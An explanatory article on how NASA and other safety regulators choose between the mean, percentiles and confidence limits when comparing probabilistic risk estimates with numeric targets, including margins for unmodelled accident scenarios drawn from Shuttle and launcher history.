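# How safety regulators specify confidence levels for meeting numeric risk targets

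## Risk targets, uncertain estimates and the statistic that is compared

A numeric risk target is a number that a regulator or operator compares with an estimated probability, frequency or expected harm. Under a typical target, a chemical plant may kill a person living at its fence no more often than once in a million years. Some targets are binding limits and others are goals. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) explains that NASA, the US space agency, has both. Its safety threshold is the highest risk to a crew that the agency will tolerate in a new design, and it affects whether the agency acquires a spacecraft at all. Its safety goal is a lower risk the programme has to work towards over the years of flying.

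An accident rate of one in a million per year is too low to measure directly, because a thousand identical plants would average only one accident in a thousand years. Analysts therefore infer the rate, usually by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident scenarios, estimates their probabilities and adds them up. These estimates rely on failure rates for valves, engines and other parts, which are also inferred. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, notes that test data on highly reliable parts are scarce, so analysts rely on databases of similar parts or on engineers' judgement.

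Each input has a range of plausible values. A computer draws one value for every input, calculates the total risk, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of accident rates. The target is a single number, so someone has to decide which summary of the distribution to compare with it. That summary is the compliance statistic, and regulators differ widely in which one they use.

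### Chance and ignorance

Any accident rate involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the chance variation that remains even if the true rate is known. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the true rate or about the model used to estimate it.

The Space Shuttle illustrates both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, put the mean probability of losing vehicle and crew at 1 in 85 per mission, with a 5th percentile of 1 in 123 and a 95th of 1 in 59. The range between those percentiles is epistemic, and better data on debris strikes or crew error could narrow it. If the probability had been exactly 1 in 85 for each of the first 129 missions, there would still have been about a 22% chance of no losses and about a 20% chance of three or more. Two Shuttles were lost. This variation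 in the number of losses is aleatory, and more study would not reduce it. Against a hypothetical limit of 1 in 75, the Shuttle would have passed on its mean and failed on its 95th percentile.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) further divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty in *NUREG-1855*, its guide to uncertainty in risk assessments. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, which covers proposed changes to a plant's licensing basis, explains how far analysts can quantify each. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values of inputs such as failure rates, and a probability distribution captures it fairly well. Model uncertainty concerns the choice of equations and hypotheses, for instance about how operators behave under stress. Analysts sometimes weight rival models, as they do for earthquake hazard, but more often adopt one and assume it holds. Completeness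 uncertainty comes from whatever the analysis leaves out. Its size is hard or impossible to determine, and there is no accepted way to calculate some contributors, such as the quality of an organisation's management.

A PRA's 95th percentile is therefore the value that the risk has a 95% probability of not exceeding, if the model is right and nothing important is missing. The top of the Shuttle's range is only about twice the bottom, but the analysis excluded spacewalks and did not explicitly model ground processing, so the narrow range is not evidence about hazards outside the model.

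### Percentiles and confidence limits

Safety regulators often use three summaries of the epistemic distribution. The median is the value that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below. The mean estimate is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. An upper percentile is a value that the true rate has a stated probability, such as 95%, of being below. All three are Bayesian here, because the analyst updates a prior distribution with data and treats the result as a degree of belief.

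A one-sided confidence limit looks similar but rests on a different argument. In frequentist statistics, the true rate is fixed but unknown, and its possible values have no probabilities. The limit comes from a procedure that would give a bound above the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated samples. The 95% is therefore not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound calculated from one sample.

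The difference can be large when accidents are few. The risk analyst Apostolakis estimated the rate of core damage from the US record of one such accident, at Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years. The resulting Bayesian distribution had a mean of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ (2.6 in ten thousand) per reactor-year, a 5th percentile of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and a 95th percentile of 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. The one-sided 95% confidence limit from the same record is about 1.2 × 10⁻³. At that rate, 3,839 reactor-years would produce 4.7 accidents on average, and one or none only 5% of the time. The Bayesian 95th percentile would therefore meet a limit of 10⁻³, but the 95% confidence limit would exceed it.

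The gap comes from the prior. Apostolakis's figures are very close to those from a prior proportional to one divided by the rate, which favours low rates. A flat prior would raise the 95th percentile to 1.2 × 10⁻³, the same as the confidence limit. The choice of prior would matter less with more accidents in the record. The chi-squared bound that engineers put on component failure rates is also a frequentist confidence limit. Britton and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods for spacecraft because parts made in small numbers have too little operating history to give useful bounds.

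Apostolakis presented the reactor calculation as a warning, because it treats the plant at Three Mile Island as interchangeable with today's reactors even though regulators imposed major changes after that accident. Similarly, four US presidents were assassinated in 211 years, or 1.9% a year, but that rate is not a modern president's risk. Raising the confidence level does not correct for using data from the wrong population.

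### The same system passing and failing

Most of the disagreement between compliance statistics shows up in one textbook case. Analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate by a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows the familiar bell curve. It cannot go below zero and it has a long tail towards high values. Two numbers fix it. The usual pair is the median and the error factor, which is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. The rest follows:

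σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

95th percentile = median × error factor

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the rate, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile.

If a system has a median accident rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year and an error factor of 10, then σ is 1.40, the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the 95th percentile is 1 × 10⁻⁴. Against a target of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, the median and the mean pass, but the 95th percentile fails by a factor of two. If the error factor rises to 100 and the median stays the same, the mean rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the target, and also fails.

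| Error factor | σ | Median per year | Mean per year | 95th percentile per year | Where the mean falls in the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 63rd percentile |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 76th percentile |
| 30 | 2.07 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 85th percentile |
| 100 | 2.80 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 92nd percentile |

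With this median and this target, the 95th percentile exceeds the target when the error factor is above 5, and the mean exceeds it when the error factor is above about 19. The median meets the target whatever the error factor, so a median rule does not penalize an applicant for uncertainty in the estimate.

A percentile rule is not always stricter than a rule based on the mean. On the logarithmic scale, the mean lies σ/2 standard deviations above the median and the 95th percentile lies 1.645 above it, so the mean is larger once σ exceeds 3.29, which corresponds to an error factor of roughly 224. For example, a median of 10⁻⁹ per year with an error factor of 300 gives a 95th percentile of 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ and a mean of 4.1 × 10⁻⁷. Against a target of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, that system passes on the percentile and fails on the mean. The mean exceeds the 90th percentile once the error factor is above about 68,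 as in the bottom row of the table, where the 90th percentile is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴.

The mean overtakes the 95th percentile at an error factor of 224 only if the median is very low, because a probability cannot exceed 1 but a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. With a median annual probability of 10⁻⁵ and an error factor of 300, more than half of the calculated mean comes from values above 1. Capping those values at 1 lowers the mean from 4.1 × 10⁻³ to about 2.3 × 10⁻³, which is below the 95th percentile of 3 × 10⁻³.

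### Where the median and the error factor come from

The formulas take both numbers as given, but in practice both are uncertain. Britton and colleagues consider a contractor who reports a failure rate of 50 per million hours without saying whether 50 is the mean, the median or the mode (the single most likely value). An analyst then adds an error factor of 9 to reflect doubt about the source. If 50 is the mean, the median is about 20. If 50 is the median, the mean is 122, and if 50 is the mode, the mean is 727. In a hypothetical choice between an established design and a redundant replacement, the interpretation of this one number changed which design looked safer.

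Britton and colleagues report that the usual practice in aerospace is to hold the mean fixed and widen the distribution around it, often without a strong reason. Greater uncertainty then shifts most of the distribution towards lower rates, and a regulator who looks only at the mean sees no change. Britton and colleagues recommend fixing the median instead, so that greater uncertainty raises the mean.

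The widths of uncertainty ranges are no more reliable. Experts asked for a 5th and a 95th percentile tend to give values closer to the 25th and the 75th. If they do, a stated error factor of 3 should be about 15, and the mean is 3.8 times the median instead of 1.25 times.

The mean also depends on how the analyst combines the inputs. Suppose an accident requires two identical pumps to fail, and their shared failure probability is uncertain. If the probability is high for one pump, it is high for the other, a dependence that NRC guidance calls the state-of-knowledge correlation. The simulation therefore has to draw one value and use it for both pumps. If it draws the two values separately from a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, the mean probability of a double failure will be about seven times too low.

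### The case for the mean and the case for a percentile

For expected harm, decision theory favours the mean. If accidents happen at a rate λ and each does harm H, the expected harm per year is λH. Averaging over the uncertainty in λ gives the mean of λ times H, so no other feature of the distribution matters. Means can also be added across hazards and plants, which is not generally true of percentiles. The best-known use of the mean is in US nuclear regulation, where the NRC initially compares mean values with its numerical guidelines when a plant owner proposes a change. Some regulators still want a percentile. They may care less about average harm than about the chance of having licensed something that breaks the limit, and a 95th-percentile rule holds that chance to 5%, given the analyst's distribution. Such a rule usually rewards an applicant for gathering evidence. It also relies less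 on the far tail, where evidence is thinnest. In the worked example, the highest 5% of possible rates account for 40% of the mean when the error factor is 10 and 88% when it is 100. These figures are also a reason to doubt the percentile, because a 95th percentile does not depend on how high those top 5% of rates are.

### Four places where caution can enter

A regulator can build in caution in four places: the target, the input data, the model and the compliance statistic.

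A regulator can set the target below the risk it would actually tolerate. NRC guidance mentions stricter acceptance guidelines as one way to compensate for hazards an analysis omits, and Dezfuli and colleagues propose subtracting a margin for such hazards from the tolerable risk.

Caution in the input data means replacing realistic failure rates with pessimistic ones, and its effect compounds quickly when factors are multiplied. For example, suppose an accident probability is the product of three independent factors, each lognormal with an error factor of 10. Multiplying their 95th percentiles gives 1,000 times the product's median. The product's 95th percentile is only about 54 times its median, so the pessimistic inputs give roughly the 99.8th percentile instead.

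Analysts build caution into the model through bounding assumptions. Reactor analysts, for example, treat every pipe break in a size category as the worst in that category. Other simplifications understate the risk, and the bias differs from one hazard to the next, so a reader cannot tell how much of the total estimate reflects caution rather than risk.

Caution built into the compliance statistic is visible, but how strict it is depends on the width of the distribution. At an error factor of 10, a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ on the 95th percentile is as strict as a limit of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on the mean. At an error factor of 3, the equivalent limit on the mean is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

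## The mean estimate: NASA's limits on loss of crew

NASA sets limits on the probability of losing a crew and compares the mean of its risk estimate with them. The agency was slow to adopt such numbers. According to *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, it tried mathematical risk analysis during Apollo, abandoned it because the results were unacceptably pessimistic, and then designed the Shuttle without it, assuming that good engineering would make the vehicle very safe.

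### From confidence intervals to a mean

NASA's human-rating rules are the conditions a spacecraft must meet before it carries the agency's astronauts. For a long time, the rules relied mainly on redundancy. By 2009, NASA had revised them so that developers would use risk analysis to decide how much and what kind of redundancy a design needed.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which oversees safety at NASA, had already criticised how the agency used risk estimates. In 2006 it complained that a recent Shuttle launch decision had focused on two of 569 known potentially catastrophic hazards, and that nobody had assessed the overall likelihood of a catastrophe. The panel welcomed the later revision of the rules but was concerned that each programme could now decide for itself what "sufficiently safe" meant, which would be especially awkward if NASA later wanted to fly its astronauts on vehicles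 built by private companies. In 2009 it recommended that NASA itself set acceptable risk levels "including confidence intervals" for each category of activity (reproduced in Groen, 2011, *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy*).

To turn a confidence interval into a pass-or-fail rule, someone must choose its width and say which end must meet the limit. NASA's rules were even more general, requiring a space system to meet probabilistic safety criteria "with a specified degree of certainty". Each criterion consisted of a limit on a measure such as the probability of loss of crew, and the degree of certainty with which a design must meet that limit. The rules left both to the requirements for particular missions. NASA (2023) later moved the sentence word for word into a technical standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, which also doesn't specify the degree of certainty.

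For flights to the International Space Station, Dezfuli and colleagues report, NASA's Administrator filled the gap with a letter that made the mean probability of loss of crew the risk measure. The Administrator also told analysts to use PRA methods similar to those used for the Shuttle, the station and Constellation, an earlier NASA programme of crewed vehicles. A limit of this kind is clear only if the method of calculation is specified too, because two teams that include different hazards can calculate very different means for the same spacecraft.

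NASA then wrote the mean into its certification requirements for commercial crew vehicles, the capsules that Boeing and SpaceX developed to carry astronauts to the station. The blog post *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk* quotes the requirement that the loss-of-crew probability distribution for a 210-day station mission "shall have a mean value no greater than 1 in 270". The company therefore has to show a whole distribution, but only the mean determines whether the vehicle complies.

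### The 2024 requirements for deep space

NASA's fullest statement on the statistic is in *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), which sets out the rules for crewed systems that travel beyond low Earth orbit, such as lunar landers. These rules do not apply to the Orion capsule or the Space Launch System rocket, which remain under the older human-rating rules.

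For a whole mission, NASA sets a Safety Reporting Threshold, the mean probability of losing the crew above which the Administrator must be notified. Its name suggests a weaker limit than the safety thresholds for station flights, which mark the highest risk NASA will tolerate. A mission that crosses a reporting threshold goes to a more senior decision-maker, who may still accept the risk.

Each programme must also define and meet its own loss-of-crew requirement, derived from the reporting threshold. This requirement is binding, although NASA can waive it if the heads of safety, engineering and health and the director of the Johnson Space Center all agree. Analysts base the figure on what the mission could achieve, typically starting from the historical record of similar systems, and may add a margin for later changes to the design or the mission. The figure is therefore partly a forecast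 of what good engineering can achieve and only partly a judgement about how much risk to astronauts is tolerable.

NASA then divides the programme's requirement into reliability allocations for the hardware that contractors supply, the only stage at which it uses confidence limits. NASA may attach one when a unit is critical to safety or to the mission and has no backup. The contractor may then have to run extra tests to demonstrate the reliability at the stated confidence, and run some units to failure to find their margins. In selected cases NASA also accepts high reliability instead of redundancy against a catastrophic hazard. In those cases a confidence limit is compulsory and must rest substantially on test data. Bayt calls for "appropriate" confidence limits but gives no general level, such as 90% or 95%.

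It makes sense to use different statistics for components and missions. A contractor can operate a valve hundreds of times and calculate a confidence limit from the results, but NASA cannot fly hundreds of Moon landings. The figure for the mission has to come from a PRA, without the repeated sampling that a confidence limit describes.

A limit on the mean is also easier to divide between phases, because means add up and percentiles generally do not. If a mission is allowed a mean loss probability of 1 in 30 and the landing is allotted 1 in 40, about 1 in 120 is left for everything else. If a programme instead gave every phase its own 95th-percentile limit, the whole mission would usually be held to a stricter limit than the sum of those limits, because the loss probabilities of independent phases are unlikely all to be near the top of their ranges.

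### Whether a mean is a degree of certainty

The 2023 standard and Bayt's 2024 requirements share most of an explanatory note on probabilistic criteria. In both, the requirements for each mission specify the degree of certainty, but only Bayt's version includes the phrase "through use of mean estimates".

Taken literally, a degree of certainty is the probability that the true risk lies below the limit, and choosing the mean does not fix that probability. If the Shuttle's risk distribution was roughly lognormal, its published percentiles place the mean at about the 54th percentile. A vehicle with the same spread and a mean exactly at the limit would therefore have a 46% chance of exceeding it. A vehicle with the same mean but an error factor of 10 would have only a 24% chance. NASA would know much less about the second vehicle but be more certain that it complied, because widening the distribution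 around a fixed mean moves most of it downwards.

The mean is easier to defend as a summary that already includes the uncertainty. For a single flight, it is the probability of losing the crew given what the analysts know. An analyst who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 50 or 1 in 200 should put the probability of losing the crew at 1 in 80, and an astronaut deciding whether to board needs only that number. On this reading, NASA's phrase is a loose way of specifying the mean as the statistic to use.

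The argument is weaker for a vehicle that will fly many times. The expected number of losses still depends only on the mean, but a wide distribution makes both repeated losses and no losses more likely. An agency that especially wants to avoid repeated losses from a bad design has a reason to look at the upper percentiles too. The 2024 requirements partly address this concern. Programmes must cover the dominant risks and their uncertainties, and carry out a sensitivity analysis of key assumptions. The people who accept the risk receive this information, but it is not part of the numerical test.

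### The limits in numbers

NASA's published limits differ by a factor of more than 30, depending on the mission and on how much of it they cover.

| What the limit covers | Probability of loss of crew | As a percentage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent to the station | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Requirement on the mean |
| Entry from the station | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Requirement on the mean |
| Whole 210-day station mission | 1 in 270 | 0.37% | Requirement on the mean |
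| Station missions | 1 in 150 | 0.67% | Threshold |
| Lunar operations, first two landings | 1 in 40 | 2.5% | Threshold |
| Whole lunar mission, first two landings | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | Threshold |

The 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 270 figures come from the same commercial crew requirements but cover different parts of the mission. Ascent and entry together may contribute a risk of 1 in 500, which leaves about 1 in 590 for the months in between, when the capsule is mostly docked at the station. The 1 in 150 threshold comes from a 2017 briefing to the advisory panel, reported in Bergin's *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks*.

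The lunar thresholds became public in March 2026, when NASA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, reported on the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* reports that the 1 in 30 figure covers everything from launch to splashdown. It puts the risk to Apollo crews at 1 in 10 and the Shuttle's actual risk at 1 in 70. The Inspector General had finished the report before NASA reorganised the programme on 27 February 2026. Under the new plan, the first landing will be Artemis IV, in 2028, and NASA will use whichever lander is ready.

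A lunar crew may therefore face nine times the risk of a station crew. One would expect such a difference if NASA sets limits based on what is achievable, but it also means that one can learn little about how dangerous a flight is from knowing that it meets NASA's limit.

### What a percentile rule would have changed

The Shuttle's estimated risk had a mean of 1 in 85 per mission and a 95th percentile of 1 in 59. To meet a limit of 1 in 85 at the 95th percentile, engineers would have had to reduce the mean to about 1 in 122, assuming the relative spread stayed the same.

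The choice between the mean and the 95th percentile would have mattered much less for judging improvements. Hamlin and colleagues also give the results of an earlier version of the analysis, with a mean of 1 in 67 and a 95th percentile of 1 in 45. In the later version, the mean was 21% lower and the 95th percentile 24% lower. They attribute the decrease mainly to changes NASA made after the loss of Columbia in 2003. NASA could have used either statistic to see that those changes were worth making.

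The uncertainty range is wider for a new vehicle. In 2017 neither of the commercial crew capsules had flown, and the programme told the advisory panel that the estimates for both were somewhat worse than NASA's targets. A panel member mentioned one current calculation that put the overall risk at 1 in 300, with a statistical range of 1 in 140 to 1 in 1,200. The highest risk in that range is more than eight times the lowest, compared with about twice for the Shuttle. A vehicle with this estimate would meet the 1 in 270 requirement on its central figure, but the pessimistic end of its range would be worse than even the 1 in 150 threshold.

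The panel member did not say which percentiles the ends of the range represented. If 1 in 140 was the 95th percentile, a rule applying the 1 in 270 limit to that percentile would have required a central estimate of about 1 in 580. Moving from one rule to the other would have required cutting the Shuttle's risk by a factor of 1.4 and the new capsule's by a factor of 2.1. A percentile rule would thus have been hardest on vehicles without a flight record. Flight data might have narrowed the range later, but NASA had to decide whether to fly the first crews before it had that data.

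The main obstacle to meeting the 1 in 270 limit was the risk of a strike by a micrometeoroid or orbital debris. For the Shuttle, Hamlin and colleagues estimated this risk at 1 in 277 for an 11.4-day mission, even after allowing for inspection, repair and crew rescue. That risk alone is almost as high as the commercial crew limit. The capsules are much smaller targets than the Shuttle, but they stay in orbit for up to 210 days.

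NASA and the companies responded by trying to lower the estimates. Bergin reports that the programme was identifying possible design changes and workarounds and studying operational measures that could improve the figures. Such changes lower the mean by lowering the risk. More data about debris would have narrowed the distribution, but under a mean rule that helps a company only if the mean also falls.

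### Comparisons and absolute claims

In a February 2017 speech, Bill Gerstenmaier, then NASA's associate administrator for human exploration and operations, objected to how people used these figures. The Space Review's *Recalculating risk* reports his view that the loss-of-crew number is good for comparing designs but not for measuring absolute risk.

He argued partly from the Shuttle's history. Before the first flights, models put the risk of losing a crew between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000. NASA later updated the models with flight data and estimated the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. Even the most pessimistic early figure was about 40 times too low. Comparing an upper percentile with the limit would not have helped much, since the whole range was wrong and the models had omitted or underestimated important ways for the vehicle to fail.

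He also argued that designers can improve the number without improving the vehicle. Adding a backup system produces "a nice bump" in the estimate, because an accident in the model then requires two failures. But the backup also makes the spacecraft more complex, and its interactions with other systems may create a failure that nobody has modelled. This complicates the claim that the figure is good for comparisons, since a design with more backups can look better than a simpler one because of what the model omits. The comparison is reliable only when the model's omissions are similar for both designs.

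In another example, Gerstenmaier said that a vehicle with a risk of 1 in 75 might be safer than one with a risk of 1 in 100 if the second figure were more uncertain. If both figures are properly calculated means, the second vehicle is still safer for a single flight. But a rule based on a percentile could rank the first vehicle as safer. If the first estimate has the Shuttle's relative spread and the second has an error factor of 3, for example, their 95th percentiles are about 1 in 53 and 1 in 42. Gerstenmaier's remark makes sense as an argument for using a percentile, or as a suspicion that the stated means leave out some of the uncertainty.

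The suspicion has some basis in how NASA has defined the estimate. Groen distinguishes three estimates: one for a first flight, before anyone has demonstrated the vehicle; one for an operational flight; and one for the design's ultimate capability, when only uncontrollable risks remain. Past programmes calculated the third. Groen notes that most of the risk in a new design comes from lack of validation rather than from random failures. A mean that is correct for a mature system can therefore be far too low for the first crew.

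Shared errors matter less when NASA uses similar methods to set the limit and to check the vehicle. The 2024 requirements rely on this, since a reporting threshold is meaningful only if the programme's analysis uses consistent assumptions and methods. If the historical estimates behind a limit are all too low by a factor of two, and so is the estimate for the new vehicle, the comparison can still give the right answer. It fails when the new vehicle differs from its predecessors in the respects that the models handle worst. SpaceX's lunar lander is a likely case, because it needs an estimated 10 to 20 tanker flights to refuel it in Earth orbit and nobody has attempted refuelling on that scale.

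Gerstenmaier asked people to be careful with the number but did not propose dropping it. He said he had no better method for measuring absolute safety. NASA's formal position is similar, and its wording has barely changed since the human-rating rules that Groen quotes. NASA says that calculated values alone are not enough to determine that a system is safe, and that compliance with a probabilistic requirement "can only be an element of the case". The rest of the case includes tolerance of at least one failure, control of individual hazards, means of crew survival and flight tests.

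NASA also uses the flight tests to validate the models behind the estimate. According to *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), the Inspector General found that the lunar landers' uncrewed demonstration flights do not have to include the life-support system, the airlocks or, on SpaceX's lander, the elevator that is the crew's only way back up to the cabin. NASA does not require the companies to demonstrate the whole sequence of ascent, return and docking either. Analysts can still calculate a mean for these parts of the mission and compare it with 1 in 40, but they will have less flight evidence for it. In October 2026 the advisory panel said it would recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for the first landing, as *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reports.

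## A margin for accidents the risk model leaves out

A scenario missing from a PRA adds nothing to any run of the simulation, so it doesn't raise the mean, the 95th percentile or the 99.9th. If the true risk is K + U, where K is the risk the model includes and U is the risk from whatever it omits, every percentile the analysts calculate is a percentile of K.

A regulator who moves from the mean to a higher percentile adds some caution, but the amount depends on how well the analysts know the failure rates of the parts they modelled, not on the size of U. The Shuttle's 95th percentile was 1.44 times its mean, but *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that the true risk of the early Shuttle was about five times what a detailed PRA would have found at the time.

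### Unknown and underappreciated scenarios

Dezfuli and colleagues call the scenarios behind this gap "unknown and underappreciated", or UU. Unknown scenarios are ones that nobody identified during design. Engineers knew about the underappreciated scenarios but underestimated their likelihood or severity because they did not understand them well enough.

Both Shuttle losses came from UU scenarios. In 1986, hot gas leaked past the O-ring seals in one of Challenger's booster rockets and ruptured the external fuel tank. In 2003, insulating foam from Columbia's tank punctured the leading edge of a wing, and hot plasma entered through the hole during re-entry. In a longer version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues classify both scenarios as underappreciated. Engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. They underestimated the danger partly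 because earlier flights had succeeded and partly because nobody had validated the foam-damage models across the full range of flight conditions.

A percentile can give some protection against an underappreciated scenario, but only if the analysts doubt their estimate enough to give it a wide range, which overconfident analysts won't do.

UU scenarios often involve interactions between parts of a vehicle that engineers did not design to affect each other. Tests of single subsystems rarely reveal these interactions, and full tests in flight conditions cost too much to repeat often. Other UU scenarios start with human error. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed more than fifty failures and other serious incidents, mostly of launchers and spacecraft, and found that human errors led to most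 of them. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered an exponent as zero instead of one. Engineers missed the mistake because they tested the software with default values. A PRA built from component failure rates would not include that accident.

### Subtracting the margin

Dezfuli and colleagues propose reserving part of the tolerable risk for UU scenarios, and they call this part the safety performance margin. The modelled risk, for which NASA uses the mean, has to fit within the rest.

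In an example with invented figures, an agency will tolerate a 1.0% chance of losing the crew on the first flights of a new capsule, and wants to reach 0.4% by the hundredth flight. The record of similar capsules suggests that UU scenarios will add 0.6 percentage points at first, which leaves 0.4% for the modelled risk. A rough first PRA gives a mean of 0.7%, so the capsule fails, although it would pass if the agency compared that mean directly with the 1.0% threshold.

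The developer can respond by changing the design to lower the modelled risk. It can also give the agency grounds for a smaller margin, for instance by simplifying the interfaces between systems or relaxing a rushed schedule. In the example, the developer does both.

| Stage (invented figures) | Tolerable risk | Margin | Limit on modelled risk | Modelled mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rough design | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.70% | Fails |
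| Revised design | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.45% | Passes |
| Tests reveal a new scenario | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.60% | Fails |
| Developer fixes the problem | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.48% | Passes |
| After 50 flights | 0.7% | 0.25% | 0.45% | 0.42% | Passes |
| After 100 flights | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.35% | 0.33% | Passes |

Dezfuli and colleagues do not accept that the margin should shrink just because tests reveal a new scenario, though a developer might argue that the model now includes a risk the margin was meant to cover. If the developer cannot bring the risk back within the limit, the agency may relax the limit only when changes in the organisation or the programme justify a smaller margin.

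Over the hundred flights, the tolerable risk falls by 60% but the limit on modelled risk falls by only 30%. Most of the required improvement comes from finding and fixing UU scenarios.

Dezfuli and colleagues also divide the burden of proof. The developer has to show that the modelled risk is within the limit, and the organisation that set the limit has to justify the margin, so developers don't choose their own allowance for risks they have missed.

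Benjamin and colleagues point out that NASA's suppliers must hold margins for cost, schedule and mass, but not for the probability of losing a crew. In 2014 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel asked for "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk of the Space Launch System and Orion and the minimum acceptable safety threshold.

### How large the missing risk has been

The best evidence comes from the Shuttle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) took the PRA from the end of the programme, which drew on 30 years of flights and both accidents, and used it to recalculate the risk at key earlier flights. For the early flights, the recalculated risk was roughly 1 in 10.

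Most estimates made during the programme were far lower. Benjamin and colleagues list a 1982 estimate, based on engineering judgement, of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A 1983 study that relied more on data gave about 1 in 35, much closer to the retrospective figure. NASA's first in-house PRA, in 1995, covered only some of the Shuttle's systems and gave 1 in 131. A similar analysis in 1998, which did not integrate the separate elements of the vehicle, gave 1 in 234.

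The retrospective figure is uncertain. NASA flew 24 flights without a loss before Challenger. If the risk were 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of that would be only about 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the figure is somewhat high.

To separate modelled risk from UU risk, Benjamin and colleagues replaced two probabilities in Hamlin's results, those for debris strikes during ascent and for catastrophic failure of the solid rocket motors. They used the much lower values that analysts assigned at the end of the programme, after NASA had dealt with the causes of both accidents. The recalculated risk is their estimate of what a detailed PRA would have found at the time. The total risk was about five times that estimate just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and about three times before the 87th.

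This method assumes that an analyst in 1986 would have rated the old booster joint as safe as the redesigned one, which is a guess because nobody carried out that PRA. It also counts only the UU scenarios that destroyed a Shuttle, so both figures omit any that remained undiscovered.

For uncrewed launchers, Benjamin and colleagues could use actual failures. The Atlas rocket failed on ten of its first 19 flights (53%). Across 19 launcher families, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% over the long run. Some of that improvement came from better control of known risks and the rest from eliminating UU scenarios. Most of these programmes had no PRA, so the split between known risks and UU scenarios is less certain than for the Shuttle.

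The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated that American nuclear reactors would have one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The world then had three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Two of them happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate. However, the world record includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design that the estimate did not cover. The American record that Apostolakis used gives a factor of about five, but it includes only one accident.

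The table converts these ratios into margins. If UU risk is r times the modelled risk, the total is (1 + r) times the modelled risk, so the total meets the threshold only if the modelled risk is no higher than the threshold divided by (1 + r). The last column applies this to NASA's threshold of 1 in 150 for station missions.

| Record | Total risk ÷ modelled risk | UU risk ÷ modelled risk (r) | Modelled risk allowed under a 1 in 150 threshold |
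|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, before flight 25 | 5 | 4 | 1 in 750 |
| Shuttle, before flight 87 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 450 |
| Molniya and Soyuz launchers, early flights | 10 | 9 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Atlas launcher, early flights | 3 | 2 | 1 in 450 |
| Delta launcher, early flights | 1 | 0 | 1 in 150 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | 3 to 9 | 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,500 |

Delta did well because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches, and those failures had already exposed most of the UU scenarios.

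Benjamin and colleagues use a ratio rather than a fixed amount because safety improvements often protect against more than the accident that prompted them. After Columbia, for example, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections could also find damage from micrometeoroids. The drawback is that the margin automatically shrinks when a developer lowers the modelled risk. If the developer does so by adding a backup system, whose interactions may create new UU scenarios, the margin shrinks even though it should grow. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the ratio works only when improvements are general.

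### Choosing a ratio and reducing it

For a new system, Benjamin and colleagues recommend choosing r according to how the programme is run. They suggest about 1 if time pressure is mild, safety takes priority over cost and the technology is familiar. They suggest about 4 for a programme like the early Shuttle, with new technology, significant time pressure and cost at least as important as safety. Extreme time pressure, as in the Soviet programme that produced Soyuz, can raise r to 9.

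Each of these values rests mainly on one or two programmes. The value of 1 is based on Delta's record, yet the source's own analysis puts Delta's UU risk close to zero. The reason may be cautious rounding or confusion between the two ratios in the table above, but the source doesn't explain which. The launcher data also cover lost vehicles, whereas NASA's thresholds concern lost crews, and a crew may survive a rocket failure if their capsule can escape.

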